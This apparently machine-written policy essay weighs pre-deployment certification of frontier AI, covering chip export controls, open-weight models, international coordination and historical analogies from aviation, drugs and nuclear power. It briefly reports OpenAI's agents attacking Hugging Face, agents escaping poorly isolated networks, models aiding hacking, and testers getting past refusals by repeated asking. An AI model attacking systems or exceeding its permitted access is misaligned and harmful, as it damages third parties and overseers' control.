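An open model that is only a few months behind the best closed models can still be much less capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that a later British-American evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

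A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Requiring certificates for American models would not stop an attacker from using GLM-5.3.

### How much of the lead a review would use

Suppose Alder leads a foreign rival by four months, or 122 days, and its model needs a 90-day review. If the rival faces no delay and all of Alder's work stops during the review, the lead shrinks by about 74%, to 32 days. A second 90-day review would leave Alder 58 days behind. If Alder started with a seven-month lead, the first review would use 42% of it. A 30-day review, the longest that Hassabis proposes, would use about a quarter of a four-month lead.

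However, Alder's engineers could usually train the next model during the review. Its lead on the market would fall to 32 days and stay there, while its lead in the laboratory would remain 122 days. Security agencies with access to the unreleased model wouldn't have to wait for the review to end either.

The laboratory lead might still shrink over time, because Alder would lose some sales and have less to spend on chips. It would shrink faster if the law also made Alder wait before using the model internally.

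The rival may be delayed too. To the extent that it relies on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, postponing Alder's release also postpones the rival's next model. A rival that wanted to sell in Alder's country would also need a certificate there. Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model, wherever it was made, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them. A ban on sales could work without their cooperation because it would bind the hospitals and banks that might buy the model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading an open-weight one.

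### Whether rivals would accept similar rules

Some foreign governments support testing before release. China already requires a security assessment before many public launches, although it mostly concerns what a service writes. On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The leaders who endorsed it want compulsory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. They also ask United Nations members to explore an institution that could verify compliance.

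According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the call's 22 signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. The call isn't binding and, as enikos.gr's *AI* notes, doesn't ask developers to slow down. Stubb said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN, but he left open where it would sit so that countries wouldn't reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.

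According to Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), 32 countries besides Finland supported the plan by November, as did Geoffrey Hinton. Libnanews describes the authority he wants, which would resemble a drug regulator, as international. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he is quoted asking only for an "independent authority", but his support for the Finnish-led plan suggests he wants international rules.

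Hinton cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, to show that releasing a product and suing the maker afterwards protects people poorly. The case also shows that one country can protect most of its people by acting alone. In the early 1960s the FDA withheld approval while other countries sold the drug, and this spared most American families, although some patients received samples through doctors. But someone had to carry thalidomide into the country, whereas people can download an open-weight model from anywhere.

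Any agreement that left out the United States and China would miss most frontier developers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in late September to what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, due to meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

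Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two governments to notify each other of incidents but not to agree on comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for sharing those reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, since China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. Exchanging test methods could still help later, because neither country could rely on the other's certificates without knowing how the other tests its models.

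On November 9, governments and AI developers pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Countries could coordinate their rules without creating a global agency to inspect every model. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulators hold developers to agreed minimum standards. The national regulator would examine Alder, so foreign inspectors would have less opportunity to learn its secrets. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

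Members would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Each member might be tempted to keep buying cheap uncertified services and leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that ignored the ban would lose its certificate and become subject to the ban.

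This design comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines, but it can't ground an aircraft. Individual countries impose the penalties. In 2021 the United States found that Mexico's aviation regulator fell below the international standard, and for more than two years it barred Mexican airlines from starting new routes to American cities.

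They also draw on the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering. Its members check one another's laws and whether they work in practice. It publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely or stop dealing with them. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that such bodies worked because failing to comply carried real penalties.

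Money laundering is a closer comparison than aviation because money and AI services both cross borders electronically, while officials can inspect an aircraft where it lands. But bank transfers include a sender and a recipient, whereas officials can't tell from a shipment of toys which model helped design them. Members could therefore probably enforce an import ban only on cloud services and on products that plainly contain a model.

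Membership is a bigger problem, because if the United States and China both stayed out, members would have to give up most of the best models or abandon the ban. Members might still have some influence without dominating the market, since reserving just over a tenth of the prize for certified models was enough to keep Alder and Birch waiting once both had started. The proposal also doesn't cover military AI, so a government could train an uncertified model for its army.

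### Chips, data centres and training runs

A country that can't persuade its rivals can try to slow them down. The United States has unusual power to do this because American companies design most of the best AI chips. On December 4, 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

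| Tool | Position in early December 2026 | What the defence package would add |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales | Commerce decides case by case whether Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's H200 | The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell class for at least 18 months |
| Limits on chipmaking machines | US controls, with some sales by allied companies still allowed | The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies, then apply US controls to foreign companies |
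| Location checks | Nvidia says it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software | The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips |
| Limits on cloud access | A Commerce rule took effect on November 19 | The AI Overwatch Act would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| Verification of training runs | The United States and China have no agreed inspections | Nothing comparable |

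Chip policy can change the American lead as much as a review can, so a government that fears losing its lead to a 30-day review should worry at least as much about large chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments.

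Smugglers can move chips after a lawful sale, so Congress wants location checks. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. If a chip were moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds. The semiconductor industry's trade association calls the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia's own tracking software weakens that claim, but tracking a cooperative customer is easier than tracking a smuggler who can disconnect the machine.

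A Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia instead of owning them. The November rule requires licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. The White House added the restrictions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, though it had not endorsed the bill by early November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Enforcement depends on knowing who the customer is. In November the department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, after months of allegations that it had helped Chinese users obtain banned chips.

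Verifying training runs would require still more cooperation. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring a registry that gives every specialised chip an identity number and records its owner. Inspectors could then look for sites large enough to train a frontier model. If each chip averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 100,000 chips 29 days. A site of that size is hard to hide, but inspectors would also need its internal records to tell training from ordinary customer use.

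Smaller runs would be much easier to miss. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 2,000 such chips could complete in 12 weeks. The model scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took over ten times as much computing. A treaty that verified only runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have missed a Chinese model just months behind the frontier.

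Controls may also encourage rivals to build their own supply chains. In the Townhall article, a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening at Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those figures don't account for how powerful the chips are, but the satellite precedent is a good reason to expect the controls to weaken over time.

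China also can't get the American controls lifted by adopting a safety standard, as it could under the certification proposal. The American controls may give the United States time for a review, but they don't give Beijing a reason to require one.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model needs a different kind of certificate, because a regulator can refuse permission before release but can't usefully withdraw it afterwards. AISI points out that once people have copied the weights, they can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. The developer can't ban a user, fix a weakness in every copy or take the model back.

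The assessor should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. In the joint evaluation that The Decoder describes, Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting. The same weights could reasonably pass the assessment when offered as a closed service with filters and monitoring, but fail it when released for download. The assessor would also have to leave a margin for better tools that attackers might build later.

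A regulator could make Alder wait several months before publishing its weights, so that defenders could first use the closed version to find and fix flaws. But it couldn't impose that wait on Zhipu or Moonshot, so the objection about foreign rivals is strongest here. If a regulator refuses to certify Alder's model because of its hacking skills, an open model with similar skills may appear within four to seven months. That delay would be useful only if defenders used it to prepare.

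Current American policy largely leaves open models alone. The White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Some developers argue that publishing the weights is the safer policy. TechCentral reports that Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, believes security comes from broad access, not technological barriers, and he has released his company's latest model openly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. AISI says that users can run an open model without sending private data to its maker, and that some kinds of safety research require access to weights. Openness also protects users from a foreign government's decisions. A Kenyan hospital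 relying on Anthropic's Fable would have lost access in June on Washington's orders, but it could have kept running a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox exploits support this argument, since attackers could have used them while users were waiting for an update. Defenders with the same model might also have found the flaws earlier, so wide access can help when defenders can act first.

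Giving defenders early access to a model is much less likely to prevent harm from biological weapons than from hacking. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. A regulator could therefore let developers publish a model with strong hacking skills after defenders have had time to use it, but still forbid the open release of any model that could substantially help someone make a pathogen.

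## How other industries came to require certification, and what order AI could follow

Certified deployment needs standards, assessors, a law and, eventually, agreements with other countries. No country has all of these for frontier AI. Other industries have had to establish similar arrangements, and their histories give some idea of which must come first and how much a disaster helps bring them about.

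### How established systems change

The Dutch scholar Frank Geels developed the best-known account of sociotechnical transitions in the early 2000s. It distinguishes three levels. A niche is a small, protected space where people try out something that can't yet compete in the ordinary market. The regime is the established way of doing things, including the rules and habits that keep it stable. The landscape is the wider setting, such as wars, elections and oil prices, which nobody inside the industry can quickly change. In *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, Schot and Geels describe niches as places to develop a technology together with its users' habits and the regulations around it.

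A regime resists change because its parts depend on one another, as cars and petrol stations do. In Geels's account, a niche usually breaks through when it has grown strong and outside pressure has weakened the regime.

Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, add that the outcome depends on whether an alternative is mature when the pressure arrives. A mature alternative can replace the old system. If no alternative is ready, established organisations change course gradually and stay in charge when the pressure is moderate, but the old system may collapse and leave several immature alternatives to compete when the pressure is sudden and severe. Gradual change can take decades. Dutch doctors linked filth to infectious disease in the 1850s, but The Hague didn't build sewers until 1893, and Amsterdam followed in 1914.

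Geels and Schot suggest four signs that an alternative is mature: one design has become dominant, powerful supporters have joined, performance for the price has improved and looks likely to keep improving, and the alternative has more than 5% of the market. AI certification clearly shows only one of these signs, powerful supporters, who include the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Assessors still use different methods, and no American developer needs a certificate to sell a frontier model. If the theory is right, a moderate shock now would mostly cause the leading companies to adjust their own practices. The White House accord, which lets each signatory hire its own auditor, fits that description.

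But the theory fits many different cases. In *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions*, Sorrell (2017) notes that scholars have applied it to steamships, factory electrification and rock 'n' roll. When a case doesn't fit, they tend to add a new pathway instead of testing the theory against a rival explanation. They also rely heavily on single historical cases, which makes it hard to tell necessary causes from events that merely happened at the time. Sorrell recommends comparing cases and asking what would have happened without a particular event. The theory is therefore useful as a list of things to look for, but a poor basis for predicting when AI certification will arrive.

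### Aircraft makers who wanted a regulator

American aviation adopted certification mainly because of commercial ambition. In 1919 President Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress took no action, according to ATC History's *FAA History*. In 1925 Congress opened airmail routes to private bidders, and the contractors became the first airlines. The reputation of barnstormers now threatened their business. The *Aircraft Year Book* blamed these travelling stunt pilots for 66% of fatal accidents in 1924.

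The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* records that companies with commercial interests in flying pushed the government to set safety standards. Some opponents distrusted government interference, and others wanted to leave the matter to the states. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926, seven years after Wilson's proposal. The act required the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

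The department published its first regulations that December, and they were only 45 pages long. They required a licence for any aircraft that carried people for hire (General Aviation News, 2011). Engineers already had usable tests, such as piling sandbags on a wing to see how much weight it could bear. The maker of the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, applied for the first certificate for an aircraft design on January 31, 1927, and received it 57 days later, on March 29, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*.

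The department then built up its capacity quickly. It had certified nine designs by the end of June 1927, 47 a year later and 170 a year after that, according to *William P MacCracken Jr*, the FAA's biography of the lawyer who ran the new programme.

### Drug laws that waited for a disaster

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of this "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not its toxicity. No law required a toxicity test, although a simple one on animals would have revealed the danger. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

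Officials at the Food and Drug Administration had wanted a stronger law for years, and women's organisations had campaigned for one. A bill had been before Congress in various forms since 1933, but much of the industry had resisted it. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

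The law let a company start selling its drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review, a weakness that some AI proposals repeat. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's Frances Kelsey had to keep declaring the application incomplete so that the deadline wouldn't pass. She was still doing so when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects.

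Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices. His bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a revised version that October. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and a drug was no longer approved automatically if the FDA didn't respond. Researchers had been running controlled trials for more than a decade, so there was already an accepted way to prove that a drug worked.

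The law's most important new requirement concerned whether drugs were effective, even though the problem with thalidomide was safety. The disaster led Congress to pass the law, but much of its content came from people who had been working on drug reform before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

Nuclear plants already needed government licences when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on March 28, 1979. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had tried to get a warning sent to other plants, but it never reached Three Mile Island.

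In December 1979, less than nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Teams that include experts from other plants visit each site, compare its work with standards of good practice and report to its managers. The industry's mutual insurer required companies to be members to get cover. The institute also circulates lessons from equipment failures and operating mistakes, which would have helped the staff at Three Mile Island.

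The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. They also mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an inspector from another company was rarely a rival looking for secrets. An accident at Alder or Birch could likewise turn the public against both, but they compete for the same customers.

Mutual inspection also needed the backing of a public authority. The institute repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

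### Social media and the limits of the pattern

Looking only at industries that adopted certification or inspection would make that outcome seem inevitable. Public concern about social media grew for two decades, but new products never came to require a certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues blame a business model that rewarded attention even when it came from outrage or addiction. Governments eventually responded with other tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates platforms already in use. Australia and then Britain barred under-16s from social media, and more than ten other jurisdictions are considering similar restrictions.

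Several things may explain the difference. Doctors could trace deaths in 1937 to a particular bottle, whereas researchers still argue about how much a platform contributes to a teenager's depression. No short test before launch could have settled that question. The companies also had little to gain from a regulator's approval, because people were joining without it.

In the other three industries, reformers had a usable test or method of inspection and could say what had gone wrong or what they feared. They usually had a proposal before the decisive moment. The drug cases suggest that both the proposal and the disaster mattered. The 1933 bill had been stuck for four years before the elixir deaths, and Congress probably couldn't have written a comparable law from nothing in eight months. Four cases can't prove a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that enough harm will produce certification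 by itself.

The first rules were also narrow. The aircraft rules dealt mainly with commercial flying, and the 1938 law required safety reviews only for new drugs. An AI law that started with a few frontier developers and a few dangers would follow that precedent.

### Where AI differs

The main obstacle to certifying AI models is that they have thousands of uses, and an assessor may not know which failure to look for. An aircraft inspector could watch a wing break and know what the result meant. The number of models is a smaller obstacle. Six developers each releasing seven models a year would produce 42, and the Commerce Department certified 38 aircraft designs in the year to June 1928, its first full year of certifying them.

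AI products also change faster. The Airster's design stayed the same during its 57-day review, but an AI developer may update its model several times in that period. Drug regulators had decades to improve their methods, often by borrowing from medicine. Carpenter and Ezell note that cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, strongly influenced the FDA's thinking about testing drugs in phases. AI assessors can borrow from computer security, but they have much less established science on how models behave to draw on.

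The largest difference is that society may not be able to learn from the worst AI accident. Engineers studied Three Mile Island for years because the containment building held and nearby communities received very little radiation. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, millions of people could die. This is a reason to learn as much as possible from smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

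### A possible order for AI

Incident reporting is the natural starting point because incidents show what the tests should look for. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that defining an incident can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure, and the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled by June 2026. An AI law could avoid some of that delay by listing a few obvious events, such as a model gaining access to an outside computer without permission, and adding others later. The law should cover models in training and internal use. In its June blueprint for federal law, OpenAI asked for reports on deployed models, a scope that could have excluded the Hugging Face attack.

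Those reports would help officials write shared standards. If many developers reported agents escaping through badly configured networks, officials could specify how to isolate a network and test the isolation. The institute expects developers to have a large influence at this stage because they have most of the expertise. It proposes that a public body publish the methods, have them independently checked and keep the final say over the text.

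Assessors can't earn accreditation until there is a standard to examine them against. The institute questions whether the government should build a market of private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Federal cloud security uses private assessors because officials couldn't review so many products themselves. For AI, a government team might start sooner and be more independent, though the institute accepts that using both government and private assessors would make sense if the number of reviews grew.

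Accredited assessors could then issue trial certificates without legal force. Two teams might examine the same model separately, and officials would check whether their findings matched. Over the next year, officials could compare the findings with reported incidents. If certified models failed as often as uncertified ones, the standard would need more work. These trials would be a niche in Geels's sense, because a bad certificate would embarrass Alder but wouldn't keep its model off the market.

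Once the trials had built up a track record, buyers and insurers could require a certificate before buying or insuring a system. Medicine shows how strong such pressure can be. Carpenter and Ezell call the American health insurance market a de facto regulator of unapproved treatments, because patients who want their insurer to pay generally need a listed product from a recognised provider.

A legal requirement would bind the developers that buyers and insurers couldn't influence. It should take effect only when there is a working appeals process and enough assessors to finish reviews on time. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if the government's evaluation was late, much as the 1938 drug law did for drug makers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a time-limited extension instead.

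Recognition abroad comes last because another government needs to know what a certificate means before accepting it. The Chicago Convention of 1944, signed 18 years after the Air Commerce Act, committed countries to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if these met minimum international standards. AI developers sell worldwide from the start, so governments would benefit from comparing test methods long before they are ready to recognise certificates.

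This order shouldn't stop Congress from passing a law early. The Air Commerce Act came before the detailed regulations, the inspectors' routine and the first certificate, and gave the department the authority to create them. Congress could likewise pay for assessors now and ban uncertified releases starting on a later date. But if officials could postpone that date whenever they thought the tests weren't ready, developers would have a reason to delay the tests. Letting only Congress move the date would make it harder for developers to put off the ban this way.

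Two measures don't need to wait for the others. An inspector can already check whether a training network has a route to the internet. The government also needs a lawful way to stop an immediate danger before the other measures are ready.

| Institution or tool | What existed in December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Duties in California and, for the most capable models, the EU; New York's start in January 2027 | A general federal duty and an agreed definition |
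| Shared standards | Developers' own safety frameworks and an EU code of practice | A public American standard that a model can pass or fail |
| Accredited assessors | Government institutes and a few small private groups | A federal licence for frontier assessors |
| Trial certificates | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | A common finding of pass or fail |
| Purchasing conditions | Federal purchasing rules for AI | A recognised frontier certificate to ask for |
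| Insurance conditions | Ordinary commercial insurance | A long record of AI losses and a federal duty to insure |
| Attestation | Processors that can prove what software they run | A regulator that uses them to check certificates |
| Emergency power to halt a model | US export controls; the European Commission's power to order a withdrawal | Published American criteria and a quick appeal |
| Legal requirement | Security assessments for some public services in China; bills in Congress | An American law |
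| Recognition abroad | A pledge in Paris to test powerful models | An agreement to accept another country's certificates |

### Building gradually or waiting for a disaster

There are good reasons to wait. A disaster can overcome opposition that has blocked a bill for years, as the elixir deaths did. Legislators also learn from it which danger is real, so they are less likely to burden companies with tests for imaginary ones. Ball's argument that developers learn mainly from use also supports waiting.

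But the timing of a disaster is a matter of luck. If the chance of a serious AI accident were 10% a year, a country that waited for one would have an even chance of still waiting after six and a half years. Once an accident happened, the country would have to find assessors and develop tests while the public demanded immediate action. The restrictions of June 2026 were a small example of officials acting without a procedure.

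Building gradually can fail too. The leading companies may use the early stages to write standards that suit their own methods, and a voluntary trial can continue for years because nobody has a strong reason to end it. The Dutch cities, for example, spent decades trying barrels and vacuum pipes on too small a scale to solve their hygiene problem.

Near misses create some of the political pressure that a disaster would, with much less harm. About three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR's team started work inside Anthropic. That was faster than the nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island. But the electricity companies created one institute for all their plants, while each AI company has negotiated its own terms with evaluators. Preparing standards and a bill now is useful whether Congress acts after a near miss or a disaster. Waiting makes sense only to someone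 who thinks that the preparation itself would do serious harm, or that a disaster will be small enough to recover from.

### Removing state law too early

A federal law could also leave the country with fewer rules than it has now. The Institute for Security and Technology gave this warning about OpenAI's blueprint, which would have Congress override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. A federal law can override state laws the day it takes effect, but developing evaluation methods and training enough assessors takes years. If the override came first, California's reporting duties could disappear before the federal system was ready to replace them.

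The July version of the FRONTIER Act carried a similar risk because its duty to hire a verifier might never take effect. If the Act overrode state law before that duty took effect, a long period could pass with neither a federal verifier nor a new state requirement.

Congress could prevent the gap by keeping each state duty in force until an equivalent federal one was operating. Developers would complain, with some justification, about following several sets of rules in the meantime. That is less of a problem while the state laws are similar, as California's and New York's are.

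### What the November elections change

The midterm elections made Congress much less likely to override state AI laws soon. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, backs a White House request for Congress to do so, according to Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground*. But Democrats, who will control Congress from January, generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* explains. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. A state could therefore be the first to try requiring certificates, though the Justice Department still has a task force for challenging state AI laws in court.

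Incident reporting has gained the most immediate support. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to assess the causes of serious incidents. Congress could therefore start collecting evidence for a standard without passing a law.

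Sen. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports. Her proposal would amount to certified deployment if failing the audit could stop a release.

Any such bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it until his term ends in January 2029. National Law Review expects many proposals to stall until the 2028 campaign, unless their sponsors attach them to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence package.

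Money may be easier to obtain than a mandate. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that Congress can decide how much agencies receive and what they may spend it on. It could use an annual spending bill to enlarge CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects lawmakers to question the centre about its staffing and independence. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks even $100 million a year would be tight, mostly because of the salaries experts can earn elsewhere and the cost of secure computers for classified work.

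The president still controls federal purchasing, because executive agencies issued the existing rules and the elections did not cancel them. His administration could ask suppliers for a trial certificate without a vote in Congress. It has shown no sign of wanting to, but the accord's signatories must hire outside auditors by December 31, and a purchasing officer could start by asking for those auditors' findings.
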